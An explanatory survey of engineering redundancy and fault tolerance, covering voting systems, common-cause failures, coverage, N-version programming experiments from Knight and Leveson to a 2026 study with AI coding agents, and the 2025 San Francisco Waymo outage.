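The current guidance, FAA's *Damage Tolerance and Fatigue Evaluation of Structure* (2011), calls detecting damage before it becomes critical "the ultimate control". It still gives high priority to structures with more than one path for the load. The FAA (1998) proposed timing the first inspection by how long a crack would take to grow from a manufacturing defect that quality control had missed. Inspections are less reliable where many small cracks can form at about the same time, because the neighboring parts that should take over the load may be cracked too. For such structures, the FAA doesn't accept inspections alone, and the manufacturer must also show that widespread cracking is unlikely within a stated operating life.

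### Fail-operational systems

A cracked airframe can keep flying until the next inspection, but if a flight-control computer fails just before touchdown, something has to take over almost at once. Continuing to operate after a failure takes more equipment than shutting down safely. Two computers that check each other are enough for a fail-safe system. If their outputs differ, the system disconnects both, because it can't tell which one is wrong. With a third computer, the system can keep operating because the two that agree outvote the faulty one.

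After one failure in a three-computer system, only two computers remain, and the next disagreement forces a shutdown. A system that identifies faults only by voting needs four computers to keep its full function through two successive failures. The designers of the Space Shuttle asked for something in between: full function after one failure and a safe return after a second. A system can use fewer computers if they reliably detect their own faults.

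Suppose each computer has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing on a trip, independently of the others. A pair that shuts down on any disagreement will do so on about one trip in 500, twice as often as a single computer would fail. A voting set of three loses its function on only about three trips in a million. However, mechanics have to replace a computer after about three trips in a thousand, and the operator has to buy, power and wire a third computer and carry its weight. Like the sump pumps, the three computers need separate power supplies. They also need separate sensors and a voter whose failure doesn't disable all three.

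Some systems need to keep working only until they can reach a safe state. An airliner has to stay controllable until it lands. A driverless car on a highway needs its steering and brakes long enough to reach the shoulder, so its backup can be too limited to finish the journey.

### Graceful degradation

When backing up every function would cost too much, designers can decide which ones to give up first. Electricity grids are designed this way to handle sudden shortages. If a large power station disconnects, the remaining generators slow down and the frequency falls below its normal 50 or 60 cycles per second. If it falls too far, more generators disconnect to avoid damage, which deepens the shortage and can black out a whole region.

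To prevent this, engineers install relays that cut off blocks of customers at preset frequencies. A small drop in frequency disconnects one block, and a larger drop disconnects another, until the remaining generators can meet the remaining demand. If a grid loses 12% of its generation and each block accounts for 5% of demand, disconnecting three blocks restores the balance, and 85% of demand still gets power. Planners try to keep hospitals and other essential users out of the early blocks.

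This works only if the designer can separate the functions and rank them beforehand. A relay cuts off a whole line, so a clinic that shares a line with a shopping center loses power at the same time. The ranking can also go out of date as new customers connect. Functions that are easier to separate can be shed in finer steps. An Airbus's flight computers, for example, give up automatic protections before basic control. As at Lusaka, people may not notice how little reserve is left in a system that still works after several failures.

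### Driverless taxis in a power outage

Unlike an airliner, a driverless taxi can stop almost anywhere, but it stops on a road that other people need. Fortune (2025) reported that autonomous vehicles generally stop when their software can't determine what to do. This is usually reasonable when only one car is affected. On December 20, 2025, a substation fire cut power to about a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's driverless taxis stopped at intersections across the city with their hazard lights on.

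According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the company's cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop but sometimes ask remote staff to confirm that it is safe to proceed. On the day of a large power outage, they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals, but so many asked for confirmation at once that a backlog formed and some waited in the road for an answer. Waymo had introduced the checks out of caution when its service was new, and they had worked in smaller outages.

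CBS News' *Waymo execs testify at San Francisco City Hall* counts 63 reported cases of cars stopped in intersections, or about one for every 110 successful crossings. The true number may be higher. A Waymo lawyer told state regulators that the number of cars stalled by the delays was a trade secret, according to SFist's *Waymo Safety Concerns During Emergencies Being Discussed In SF Hearing* (2026). CBS News also gives a different explanation from Waymo's, that the cars lost their connection when the mobile network failed. Both causes may have contributed. In either case, cars stood in the road because they were waiting for people who could not answer in time.

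Emergency crews were using the roads that the stalled cars blocked. Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026) quotes the mayor's 5:46 p.m. text to Waymo's chief executive about a car blocking a fire truck on its way to an active fire. A city supervisor said that stalled cars had also hindered emergency vehicles trying to reach the burning substation. Waymo paused its service at 6 p.m. and later acknowledged that city agencies had struggled to reach the company that evening.

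Stopping to ask for help is safe only if few cars do it at once. About 70 remote staff were on duty at any time for Waymo's entire fleet, which Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026) puts at more than 2,500 vehicles. That may be enough when cars need help independently, but in a blackout they all meet dark signals at the same time, and this shared cause can overload the staff. Suppose each request takes one minute, so the staff can answer 70 a minute. If 100 arrive every minute, then after ten minutes 300 are waiting and a new request takes more than four minutes to be answered.

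Waymo responded by giving the cars information about regional outages so that they could cross dark intersections "more decisively". This should reduce the backlog, but it removes some human checks on individual crossings. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, wanted the government to require backup remote operations for catastrophic failures. Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, argued that regulators should now demand proof that the cars could cope with an earthquake.

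Heavy traffic, like a power cut, can strand a driverless fleet. ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026) describes dozens of Waymo cars stuck in traffic after a fireworks show. Some ran out of power and needed a tow. The mayor then asked the state for new standards for driverless cars during major events and emergencies (ABC7 San Francisco, *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown*, 2026). In November 2026, Waymo agreed to suspend its San Francisco service before heavy rain and unusually high tides arrived (St. Clair, *SF mayor says Waymo agrees to pause service Monday ahead of storm*, 2026). An early pause lets the cars get off the road while it is still passable, but leaves people without the service during the storm.

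## How much reliability redundancy adds in theory

The estimate of three failures in a million trips for three voting computers assumes that the computers fail independently, that the voter never fails, and that a faulty computer can't harm the others. If any of these assumptions is wrong, redundancy adds less reliability than estimated, and an extra unit can even make the system less reliable.

### Voting

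Suppose each unit gives the right output with probability R, independently of the others. A two-out-of-three system is right if all three units are right, which has probability R³. It is also right if exactly two are, which has probability 3R²(1 − R), because any of the three could be the wrong one. Together,

R(system) = R³ + 3R²(1 − R) = 3R² − 2R³

Units with a reliability of 0.9 give a system with 0.972, and units with 0.99 give 0.9997. But units with 0.6 give only 0.648, and units with 0.4 give 0.352, which is worse than a single unit. Subtracting R from the formula shows where voting stops helping:

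3R² − 2R³ − R = R(1 − R)(2R − 1)

For any R between 0 and 1, the first two factors are positive, so the sign depends on 2R − 1, and voting helps only if R exceeds 0.5. Below that, each unit is usually wrong, and the majority is wrong even more often.

This threshold matters for long missions because reliability falls with time. A computer that fails at a constant rate and lasts 10,000 hours on average has a less than 0.5 chance of still working after about 6,900 hours. From then on, it is more likely to be working than a voting set of three such computers without repairs. The set's average life is also shorter, about 8,300 hours, because the set fails when its second computer does. Voting suits a flight of a few hours followed by maintenance better than a spacecraft that nobody can repair.

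The mathematician John von Neumann (1952), in *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components*, derived the same curve in terms of errors. The work began as lectures at the California Institute of Technology and appeared in print in 1956. He wanted to know how a computer made of unreliable parts could give reliable results. His first answer was to feed the same data to three identical machines and accept the majority result. He also allowed for a faulty voter. If each machine errs with probability η and the voter with probability ε, the output is wrong when the majority is wrong and the voter works, or when the majority is right and the voter errs:

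output error = ε + (1 − 2ε)(3η² − 2η³)

If a machine repeats the vote at successive stages, its error rate settles slightly above the voter's own error rate, ε. A voter that errs 8% of the time leaves an error rate of about 10%, however many stages there are. If the voter errs one time in six or more, the error rate grows with each stage until the output is no better than a coin toss.

Tripling everything also takes a lot of parts. In von Neumann's construction, each further step in a calculation roughly triples the number of parts. For a calculation 160 steps deep, this multiplies them by about 2 × 10⁷⁶, a number he put somewhat above the number of electrons in the universe. His alternative was to replace each wire with a large bundle and treat the bundle as "on" if at least 93% of its wires were. He calculated that a computer with 2,500 vacuum tubes, whose components err in 0.5% of their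 operations, would need about 14,000 copies of every wire to run eight hours between errors. With 25% more copies, the machine would be 1,600 times more reliable.

Such a steep gain depends on independence. Von Neumann had to scramble the wires between stages to keep errors randomly distributed, because otherwise they could build up. Without independence, he could guarantee only that the output's error rate was at most the sum of the error rates of the voter and its three inputs. He also called his assumption of a constant error rate "unrealistic", because the rate may vary with the inputs, over time and between components.

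If a system has a safe state, two units can protect it better than three. A pair that shuts down on any disagreement gives a wrong output only if both units fail, with probability q² if each fails with probability q. A voting set of three fails with probability of about 3q². *Review of Software Design Diversity* (Bishop, 1995) applies this comparison to separately written programs, on the pessimistic assumption that all faulty programs contain similar faults. If 90% of programs are free of faults, a set of three outvotes any faults with probability 0.97, while a pair avoids an unsafe output with probability 0.99 by stopping more often.

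### Common causes

Independence is the hardest of these assumptions to meet. To allow for shared causes, engineers often divide a unit's failures into two groups. Let b be the common-cause fraction, the share of q due to causes that disable the unit's duplicates too. (The literature calls it the beta factor, though it has nothing to do with the reliability index β.) A common cause strikes with probability bq and disables every unit. Each unit also fails on its own with probability (1 − b)q, so all n do so with that probability raised to the power n. If the system needs only one working unit,

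system failure ≈ bq + ((1 − b)q)ⁿ

The formula is approximate because it counts twice the rare cases in which both things happen.

With q = 0.01 and b = 0.05, a single unit fails with a probability of 0.01, two units with 0.00059 and three with 0.00050. If failures were independent, the probabilities for two and three units would be 0.0001 and 0.000001. The third unit adds almost nothing because common causes already account for most of the pair's failures. Adding units can't bring the probability below bq, so redundancy can reduce it by at most a factor of 1/b, which is 20 here, and the second unit alone reduces it by a factor of 17.

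An engineer who can make only one more improvement should therefore look first at the shared causes of failure. Removing half of them lowers the pair's failure probability from 0.00059 to 0.00034, which is more than adding a third unit would lower it.

The common-cause fraction also affects how reliable each unit must be. Littlewood (1996), in *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures*, cites a calculation for a two-out-of-three system that may fail on at most one demand in 1,000. Each unit could fail on up to 18 demands in 1,000 if the units failed independently, but must fail on fewer than 5 with realistic common causes. If the formula is adapted to voting, a common-cause fraction of about 0.19 would produce the lower limit.

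Littlewood doubts that b stays constant as the units improve. Better maintenance may remove the failures that affect one unit at a time but leave the shared ones. If it halves the independent failures in the example, each unit's failure probability falls from 0.01 to 0.00525, but b rises from 0.05 to about 0.095. The pair then fails with a probability of 0.00052, only slightly lower than before. An engineer who kept b at 0.05 would calculate 0.00029 and believe the work had halved the risk. The methods that make units more reliable may also find shared faults just as well. Littlewood found little hard evidence either way.

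### Coverage

A spare helps only if the system can stop using the unit that failed. According to Hitt and Mulcare, a fault-tolerant system has to detect the error, assess the damage, recover and isolate the fault. If nothing contains the fault, its effects can spread to working parts. Suppose two sump pumps share a discharge pipe, and each has a one-way valve to stop water from flowing back. If the main pump fails and its valve sticks open, the second pump pushes water back through the failed one into the pit, and the basement floods even though the second pump works. A third pump on the same pipe would add another valve that could stick.

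Coverage, c, is the probability that a component's failure is detected and isolated before it brings down the system. Each unit can then do one of three things. It works with probability 1 − q, fails harmlessly with probability cq, or fails and takes the system with it with probability q(1 − c). The system survives if no unit does the last of these and at least one unit works. The chance that none of the n units brings down the system is (1 − q(1 − c))ⁿ. This includes the case in which all n fail harmlessly, with probability (cq)ⁿ, which leaves nothing to do the job. Subtracting that case gives the system's reliability, so

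system failure = 1 − (1 − q(1 − c))ⁿ + (cq)ⁿ

With q = 0.01 and c = 0.99, a system with two units fails with a probability of 0.000298, with three units 0.000301 and with four 0.00040. Each new unit makes the system less likely to run out of working units, but adds about 0.0001 to the risk that one unit will disable the rest. From the third unit on, the added risk is larger than the benefit.

| Units | Independent failures | Common causes, b = 0.05 | Coverage, c = 0.99 | Coverage, c = 0.999 |
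|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 0.0001 | 0.00059 | 0.000298 | 0.000120 |
| 3 | 0.000001 | 0.00050 | 0.000301 | 0.000031 |
| 4 | 0.00000001 | 0.00050 | 0.000400 | 0.000040 |

The best number of units depends on the coverage. As a rough rule, adding a unit to a system of n helps if (cq)ⁿ is greater than q(1 − c). With a coverage of 0.99, the third unit narrowly fails this test. With 0.999, the third passes easily but the fourth fails. Improving the coverage of a three-unit system from 0.99 to 0.999 makes it almost ten times as reliable, which no number of extra units could do. A second unit helps only if c exceeds 0.5. Below that, a failed unit usually disables its partner, so a single unit is more reliable than two.

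The formula assumes that every unit is always connected and so can do damage. A spare that is switched on only when needed can't disturb the other units before then. With such spares and c = 0.99, the failure probability levels off at about 0.0001 instead of rising. However, a fault in an idle spare may go unnoticed until someone tries to use it.

### Programs that fail on the same inputs

If two computers run the same program, a fault in it affects both, so b is 1 for such faults. Programs that separate teams write to the same specification may share only some mistakes, and a single fraction doesn't describe this well.

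Programs can be given failure probabilities because nobody can predict which inputs they will receive, as Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) explain in *Modelling software design diversity*. This is true even though programs don't wear out and the same input normally produces the same failure every time. A fault makes a program fail on some unknown set of inputs, and the program fails when it happens to receive one of them.

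The standard model comes from Eckhardt and Lee's 1985 NASA memorandum, *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*. They imagine everyone who might write a program to a given specification, and define θ(x) as the proportion of those programs that fail on input x. θ(x) is near zero for easy inputs and higher for those that many programmers get wrong.

Now pick two programs at random. On a particular input x, each fails with probability θ(x) regardless of the other, so both fail with probability θ(x)². To get the overall probability, average this over all inputs, weighted by how often each occurs. The average of a square equals the square of the average plus the variance, so

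probability that both fail = E[θ²] = E[θ]² + Var(θ)

E[θ] is the probability that a single program fails. If two programs failed independently, the probability that both fail would be E[θ]². A variance can't be negative, so on average, programs written in this way fail together at least as often as independent ones would. The two rates are equal only if every input is equally difficult, which Eckhardt and Lee consider unlikely in most applications.

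Suppose θ, the probability that a program fails on a given input, is 0.1 on 1% of inputs and 0 on the rest. A single program then fails with probability 0.001, and if two programs failed independently, both would fail on the same input with probability 0.000001. The actual probability is 0.01 × 0.1² = 0.0001, which is a hundred times as high. This can happen even if the programmers never talked to each other or copied anything, because when one program fails, the input must be one of the difficult ones, on which the other program fails 10% of the time instead of 0.1%.

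Eckhardt and Lee illustrate the effect with two coins that are always tossed under the same condition. Each coin lands tails with probability 0.4 under one condition and 0.6 under another. If the two conditions are equally likely, each coin lands tails half the time, but both land tails with probability 0.26, not the 0.25 that independence would give. The tosses are independent within each condition but correlated overall because the coins share the condition.

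The same reasoning applies to hardware. Littlewood describes a model by Hughes (1987) in which the operating environment takes the place of the input. If one of two identical cooling pumps fails to start, the environment is probably harsh, so the other pump is more likely to fail too. If each pump fails with probability p, the probability that both fail is between p² and p. It reaches p if every environment stops either all such pumps or none, as when the storm cuts the power to both sump pumps.

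Voting among three programs doesn't remove the problem. The probability that the vote fails is the average of 3θ² − 2θ³ over all inputs. In the example with θ = 0.1, this is 0.00028, which is less than four times better than a single program. If the programs failed independently, the vote would be more than 300 times better.

Eckhardt and Lee also calculated results for larger sets of programs. They had no measurements of θ, so they assumed a distribution they thought reasonable, in which about 99% of inputs cause no program to fail and each of the rest causes at most 10% of programs to fail. A single program then fails with a probability of 0.0002. Voting among five programs reduces this about a hundredfold, but an engineer who assumed the programs failed independently would expect a reduction of more than 100,000 times. That engineer would also expect five programs to be enough to get below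 one failure in a billion, when it actually takes 17 under this distribution.

Adding programs doesn't always make a majority-vote system more reliable. On an input that more than half of all programmers would get wrong, the majority is usually wrong too, and it is wrong more often as programs are added. In one of Eckhardt and Lee's examples, such inputs keep the failure probability from falling below 5 in a million, however many programs are used. In another, reliability peaks at seven programs and then declines slightly, though the system remains better than a single program. They also construct a case, which they call perhaps highly unlikely, in which 60% of programs fail on some inputs and none fail on the others, so a single program is more reliable than any majority vote. This can happen even when the average failure rate is low, because more than half of programs can still fail on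 particular inputs.

Knowing how often pairs fail together isn't enough to predict how much a third unit would help. Take the earlier units with q = 0.01 and b = 0.05, whose pairs fail with a probability of 0.00059. Programs with a θ of 0.059 on about 17% of inputs and 0 on the rest have the same failure probabilities, singly and in pairs. But if the system needs only one of three to work, it fails with a probability of 0.00050 with the units and 0.000035 with the programs. Adding the third unit therefore reduces the failure probability by only about 15%, while adding the third program reduces it by a factor of about 17. This is because a common cause disables every unit, whereas each program still has about a 94% chance of handling a difficult input correctly.

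Bishop describes how the logic of a task can make some inputs reveal faults in both programs. Suppose an alarm should sound if any of several conditions is true, and each program sometimes misses one of them. The mistake shows only when all the other conditions are false, since otherwise the alarm sounds anyway. If those other conditions are all false 10% of the time, both programs' mistakes can show only during that same 10%, so the programs fail together ten times as often as independence predicts, even if the mistakes are unrelated.

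### Using different methods

Eckhardt and Lee assume that all the programmers come from the same population, so the same inputs are difficult for each program. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, allow the programs to come from different development methods, which may have different difficult inputs. If θ_A(x) is the proportion of programs by method A that fail on input x, and θ_B(x) is the same for method B, then for one program of each kind

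probability that both fail = E[θ_A θ_B] = E[θ_A] × E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

The covariance measures whether inputs that are difficult for method A also tend to be difficult for method B. Unlike a variance, it can be negative, which happens when inputs that are difficult for A tend to be easy for B. The programs then fail together less often than they would if they failed independently.

Suppose each method produces programs that fail 10% of the time on 1% of inputs and never on the rest. If the same inputs are difficult for both methods, the pair fails with a probability of 0.0001, as before. If no inputs are difficult for both, the programs never fail together. If the methods share a tenth of their difficult inputs, the probability is 0.00001, which is a tenth of the probability from using one method twice but ten times what independence would give. Chance alone would make the methods share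 one in a hundred of their difficult inputs. To beat independence, they must share fewer than that, so each method must tend to be more reliable on the inputs that are difficult for the other.

Littlewood extends the argument to hardware. For example, a blackout disables an electric sump pump but not one driven by city water pressure, while a burst water main disables only the second. Bishop reports a software case in which one program's fault could only turn a correct 0 into a 1 and the other's could only turn a correct 1 into a 0, so the two were never wrong at the same time.

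If two programs by method A fail together as often as two by method B, a mixed pair is on average at least as reliable as a pair from one method. But diversity doesn't make up for a much worse method. If programs by method B fail half the time on the inputs where A's fail 10% of the time, a mixed pair fails together with a probability of 0.0005, five times as often as two programs by method A.

### Values that theory can't supply

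These formulas show what follows from b, c and the covariance, but not what their values are. Measuring them takes a lot of evidence.

With q = 0.01 and b = 0.05, a common cause disables a pair about once in 2,000 demands, so an operator would need about 20,000 demands to see ten such failures. A safety system that has to start once a month would take over 1,600 years to reach that number, so analysts combine records from many plants. Ma, Atwood and Schroeder (2021), in *Developing Generic Prior Distributions for Common Cause Failure Alpha Factors*, describe a database for American nuclear plants in which two analysts classify each event before others review it. Even so, they write that identifying common-cause failures remains subject to engineering judgment.

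Engineers can test coverage by deliberately introducing faults and checking whether the system handles them. If it handles all of 300 randomly chosen faults, they can be 95% confident that c is at least 0.99. Showing that c is at least 0.999 takes about 3,000 faults, all handled. As the table shows, this difference determines whether a third unit is worth having. The tests also have to use the kinds of faults that occur in service, and the faults most likely to escape detection may be those that nobody thought to introduce.

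The covariance is even harder to measure. To show with 95% confidence that a mixed pair of programs fails together on fewer than one in a million inputs, testers would have to run about three million representative inputs without a joint failure. That result would apply only to the pair they tested, whereas the covariance describes all the programs that the two methods might produce. The particular programs a customer buys may be much better or worse than average. Eckhardt and Lee point out that two programs may share no failing inputs even if their methods perform no better than independence on average. They compare judging a method by one such pair to calling a coin biased after two heads in two tosses.

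Testing can also change how much reliability redundancy adds. Popov and Littlewood's *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* studies how debugging makes each program more reliable but may make the programs less diverse. If testers remove only the faults that the programs don't share, both programs improve but the pair gains little.

Littlewood concludes that if nobody can measure how much redundancy has improved the reliability of a particular safety-critical system, claims about that reliability should rest only on conservative assumptions. For a parallel pair with perfect coverage and no evidence about dependence between the units' failures, an engineer can safely claim only that the pair fails no more often than a single unit.

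## Experiments on independently written programs

Eckhardt and Lee's model predicts that separately written programs will fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent, but not how much more often. To measure this, researchers asked people to write several programs, called versions, to one specification, then ran them all on the same inputs and counted the failures. Running several versions and voting on their outputs is called N-version programming, which Liming Chen and Algirdas Avizienis proposed in the late 1970s. Avizienis conjectured that if programmers worked separately, their mistakes would seldom cause similar errors at the same time.

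### Faults in the specification

In the early experiments, the faults that versions shared came mainly from the specification. Bishop describes an experiment at KFK, a German nuclear research center, where three programs for shutting down a reactor contained 104 faults. Only 12 came from the specification, but these included 10 of the 18 faults that survived testing. A tester who works from the same specification may not notice what it leaves out.

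In the Project on Diverse Software, experienced teams in England, Norway and Finland each wrote a simple reactor protection program. When the researchers compared the outputs, every fault they found came from an omission or ambiguity in the requirements. The teams had often interpreted the requirements differently, so five of the faults each appeared in only one program, but two appeared in two programs. A majority vote among the three programs could overrule a fault in one program but not a fault shared by two.

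### Knight and Leveson's experiment

In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested whether independently written programs fail independently. In two earlier experiments, researchers had taken agreement between two programs as proof that both were right, so they could not have detected a shared error. To keep faults in the specification from determining the result, Knight and Leveson chose a problem that another team had already used and rewrote the parts of the specification that had confused that team's programmers.

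The 27 programmers were students, nine at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine. Each wrote a Pascal program for a simplified missile defense system. The program reads up to 100 radar points, checks 15 geometric conditions and decides whether to launch an interceptor. The students received 15 worked examples and instructions not to discuss the project with one another. To enter the experiment, a program had to pass 200 random tests. Each program got a different set of tests, because a common set might have removed shared faults from all of them.

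Knight and Leveson then ran every version on the same million random inputs and compared the results with those of a "gold" program that had already been through several million tests. Each run produced 241 results, and they counted the run as a failure if any result differed from the gold program's.

Most of the programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the other 21 failed between 2 and 9,656 times. (*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) counts 24 failing programs, but the original table lists 21.) If the programs had failed independently, two or more would have failed together on about 127 tests, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?*. They failed together on 1,255, which is about ten times as many and about 100 standard deviations above what independence predicts, so chance can't explain the difference. At least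 three programs failed on 704 of those tests, and eight failed on two of them.

Version 20, from Irvine, failed on all 323 tests that version 8, from Virginia, failed. Version 20 failed 936 times in total. If the two programs had failed independently at these rates, they would probably never have failed on the same test. Versions 12 and 14 likewise failed whenever version 7 did, so a vote among those three would have been no more reliable than version 7 alone.

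The programs contained 45 faults, and about half involved more than one program. Four students compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves. In exact arithmetic this makes no difference, but the cosine hardly changes near 0 and 180 degrees, so at limited precision two different angles can appear equal. Other students tested whether three points lie on a straight line by measuring the angle at one of them. They checked for an angle of zero but forgot that 180 degrees also means a straight line. Knight and Leveson attribute these faults to gaps in the students' knowledge of numerical analysis and geometry, not to the specification.

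Programs that share a fault don't always fail together. The cosine mistake caused between 71 and 206 failures in each of the four programs, but only eight tests made more than one of them fail. Programs with different faults can also fail together if the same unusual input exposes both faults. The number of faults that versions share is therefore a poor measure of how often they fail together.

Voting still helped. A single version failed on about 700 tests on average, and a voting set of three on about 37, which made the set about 19 times as reliable. If the same versions had failed independently, the average set would have failed about once, an improvement of more than 600 times. Knight and Leveson concluded that N-version programming may be less reliable than it would be if its versions failed independently, not that it is useless, and they limited this conclusion to the problem they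 had used.

### The critics and the reply

Avizienis, of the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), and three of his former students argued that Knight and Leveson had tested casual programming, not N-version programming. Knight and Leveson answered them point by point in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, almost five years after their first results.

The critics considered 200 tests far too few for critical software. Knight and Leveson replied that the students had already tested their own programs, and that the 200 tests served only to screen out versions unfit for the experiment. The average version in their experiment failed on 0.07% of inputs, against 27% in an earlier UCLA experiment by John Kelly, one of the critics. Voting among three of Kelly's versions lowered the failure rate only to 20%. Knight and Leveson admitted that the comparison may be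 unfair, because Kelly may have chosen difficult inputs.

The critics also pointed to a later UCLA experiment with six flight-control programs, in which only one pair of identical faults was among the 82 that the programmers removed before acceptance. Knight and Leveson objected that nobody had reported how often those programs failed together. Tests after acceptance found five more faults, two of which were an identical pair. This suggests that testing may remove unshared faults more readily than shared ones, though five faults are too few to establish it.

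Another critic, Mark Joseph, also disputed what counts as a failure. He argued that a voting system fails only if a majority of versions give the same wrong answer. Knight and Leveson replied that a system that gives no answer has failed too. Joseph's definition suits systems that have a safe state, but Knight and Leveson's is more appropriate when there isn't one.

Avizienis and Michael Lyu thought the missile problem was too small to allow much diversity. Its specification was 6 pages long, while UCLA's specification for the flight-control problem was 64. Knight and Leveson said their specification was short because they had deliberately left out how the programs should do the work. The UCLA specification prescribed algorithms and intermediate results, which gave the programmers fewer chances to differ. A voter needs comparable outputs, but every intermediate result that the versions must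 agree on makes their designs more alike.

Knight and Leveson had the stronger case on independence. NASA sponsored an experiment in which 20 programs for an aircraft's motion sensors were written by a method close to UCLA's. Kelly was among the researchers who analyzed them, and they also rejected the hypothesis that the programs failed independently.

The critics had better evidence for their claim that better programming practice reduces shared faults. Bishop estimates that Knight and Leveson's programs had about 3 faults per 1,000 lines of code. In a later flight-control experiment, Lyu and a colleague used stricter rules for communication and much more testing, and the rate fell to 0.5 after one acceptance test and 0.05 after a second. After the second test, 11 of their 12 programs had no known faults. But careful work also makes a single program more reliable, so these results don't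 show that the extra versions were worth the money.

Bishop adds that the missile problem may be close to a worst case. Its specification combines many conditions so that one can hide a mistake in another, as in the earlier alarm example. He estimates that this could make joint failures ten to a hundred times as common as independence predicts, even without related mistakes. However, this effect had little scope in NASA's sensor problem, where the average triple was still only about four times as reliable as a single version.

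### Does voting pay without independence?

In 1997 the software engineer Les Hatton argued that voting can be worth the cost even if versions often fail together. He judged that three ordinary versions would usually be more reliable than one excellent version built for the same money, because voting improves reliability more than state-of-the-art development does. Based on Knight and Leveson's figures, a single version would need to be about 19 times as reliable as an ordinary one to match the average group of three. He also thought that the advantage of voting would grow as the target for reliability rose.

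Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2000), in *N-version design Versus one Good Version*, tested this last claim on existing data. To imitate a better development process, they removed Knight and Leveson's worst versions one at a time. The gain from voting first fell from 19 times to 7, then rose unevenly to 92 times with 15 versions removed, which broadly supports Hatton. In the NASA data, however, the gain shrank as the programs improved. Voting made programs that failed on 6,387 inputs in a million 64 times as reliable, but those that failed on 38 in a million only about twice as reliable.

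Littlewood, Popov and Strigini acknowledge that neither experiment was meant to answer this question. They conclude that nobody can tell in advance which pattern a new project will follow, so Hatton's argument can't justify a general rule. The argument does correct the common mistake of rejecting voting just because the versions fail together. The developer has to compare three versions with whatever else the same money would buy.

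That comparison is hard to make because researchers have seldom tried the alternatives side by side. In their 2001 review, Littlewood and colleagues cite a system built to commercial standards, in which a second version caught about 70% of the first version's failures. Adding a second version can cost up to twice as much as building one, but removing 70% of a program's failures by further testing might cost even more. The faults that cause the most failures tend to appear first, so each later fix usually prevents fewer failures.

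### A repetition with coding agents

In 2026, Ron and colleagues repeated the experiment with AI coding agents, which are language models equipped with tools to write, run and correct code. Agents can write dozens of versions more cheaply than recruited students can. The researchers ran 23 models through five tools, such as Claude Code and Cursor, and asked each model to write one program from the original specification in each of three programming languages. Of the 69 resulting configurations, 12 did not deliver a program in the required form, five produced programs that crashed and four produced programs that gave wrong answers in the 200-case acceptance test. The other 48 programs went on to a million random tests.

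| | Students, 1986 | Coding agents, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Versions tested | 27 | 48 |
| Versions that never failed | 6 (22%) | 27 (56%) |
| Joint failures expected if independent | 127 | 115 |
| Joint failures observed | 1,255 | 429 |
| Mean failures of a single version | about 700 | 387 |
| Mean failures of a triple | 37 | 131 |

More of the agents' programs than of the 1986 students' were free of failures, though Shape of Code notes that people in later experiments also did better than those students. Joint failures were 3.7 times as common as they would be if the programs failed independently. This ratio understates the dependence because one program failed 10,469 times, more than all the others combined, and chance overlaps between its failures and theirs account for about 85 of the 115 joint failures expected under independence. Without that program, the expected number would be about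 30, and the observed number would still be at least 419.

Most of the joint failures came from a single mistake in geometry. Two of the 15 conditions depend on whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. A program should check this by finding the smallest circle that encloses the points. Many of the agents' programs instead computed the circumcircle, the circle that passes through all three.

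If no angle of a triangle is above 90 degrees, its circumcircle and smallest enclosing circle are the same. If one angle is above 90 degrees, the smallest enclosing circle has the longest side as its diameter, and the third point lies inside it. For example, for the points (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1), a circle of radius 5 around (5, 0) encloses all three, but the circumcircle has a radius of 13. If the given radius is 6, the points fit, but a program that uses the circumcircle wrongly reports that they don't.

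Ron and colleagues trace most of the errors to weaknesses in the specification. That seems doubtful for the circle, since the specification calls for a test of whether the points fit and the programs tested something else. It is more convincing for a rarer failure involving angles. Two ways of measuring an angle are equivalent in exact arithmetic but can give different answers in very close cases. The specification doesn't include a rule for choosing between them, so a program failed if its method differed from the reference program's.

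Ron and colleagues also evaluated all 17,296 possible triples of the 48 versions. Voting cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131, and 68% of triples never failed, compared with 56% of single versions. No triple failed more than 419 times, while the worst single version failed 10,469 times. They consider this clear evidence in favor of N-version programming with coding agents.

Voting helped most of these programs less than the averages suggest. The 47 versions other than the worst failed about 173 times each on average, so much of the improvement came from outvoting one bad program. About 60% of all triples contained at least two versions that never failed, which is enough to guarantee a correct vote. Voting gave a further benefit in about 9% of triples, where two or more members had faults but never failed on the same test, so the majority was still always correct.

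Voting could do little to correct the shared mistake. Triples that failed any tests failed about 416 on average, close to the maximum of 419, because at least two of their members were wrong on the same inputs. Using a different language or tool often made no difference, as 121 pairs among the 48 versions failed exactly the same tests, including 81 pairs written in different languages and 87 produced with different tools. These shared failures may be why voting reduced the average number of failures only threefold, compared with 19-fold for the students' programs.

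None of the 11 admitted programs from Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, failed. A developer who happened to choose one of them would not have needed voting. But all 48 programs had passed the same kind of acceptance test, so the developer could not have known which to choose based on that test alone.

Each configuration wrote only one program, and another run might give different counts. The models also have overlapping training data, and some are successive versions of one another. Ron and colleagues can't separate the effect of this common background from that of the problem's difficulty. Students without this background had already made shared mistakes because the problem was difficult.

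### Other problems and real conditions

The students' programs were at most about 1,000 lines long. Knight and Leveson point out that many faults in large systems arise where components connect, so their result applies only to duplicating small parts. They consider this realistic, because few projects could afford to write a whole system three times.

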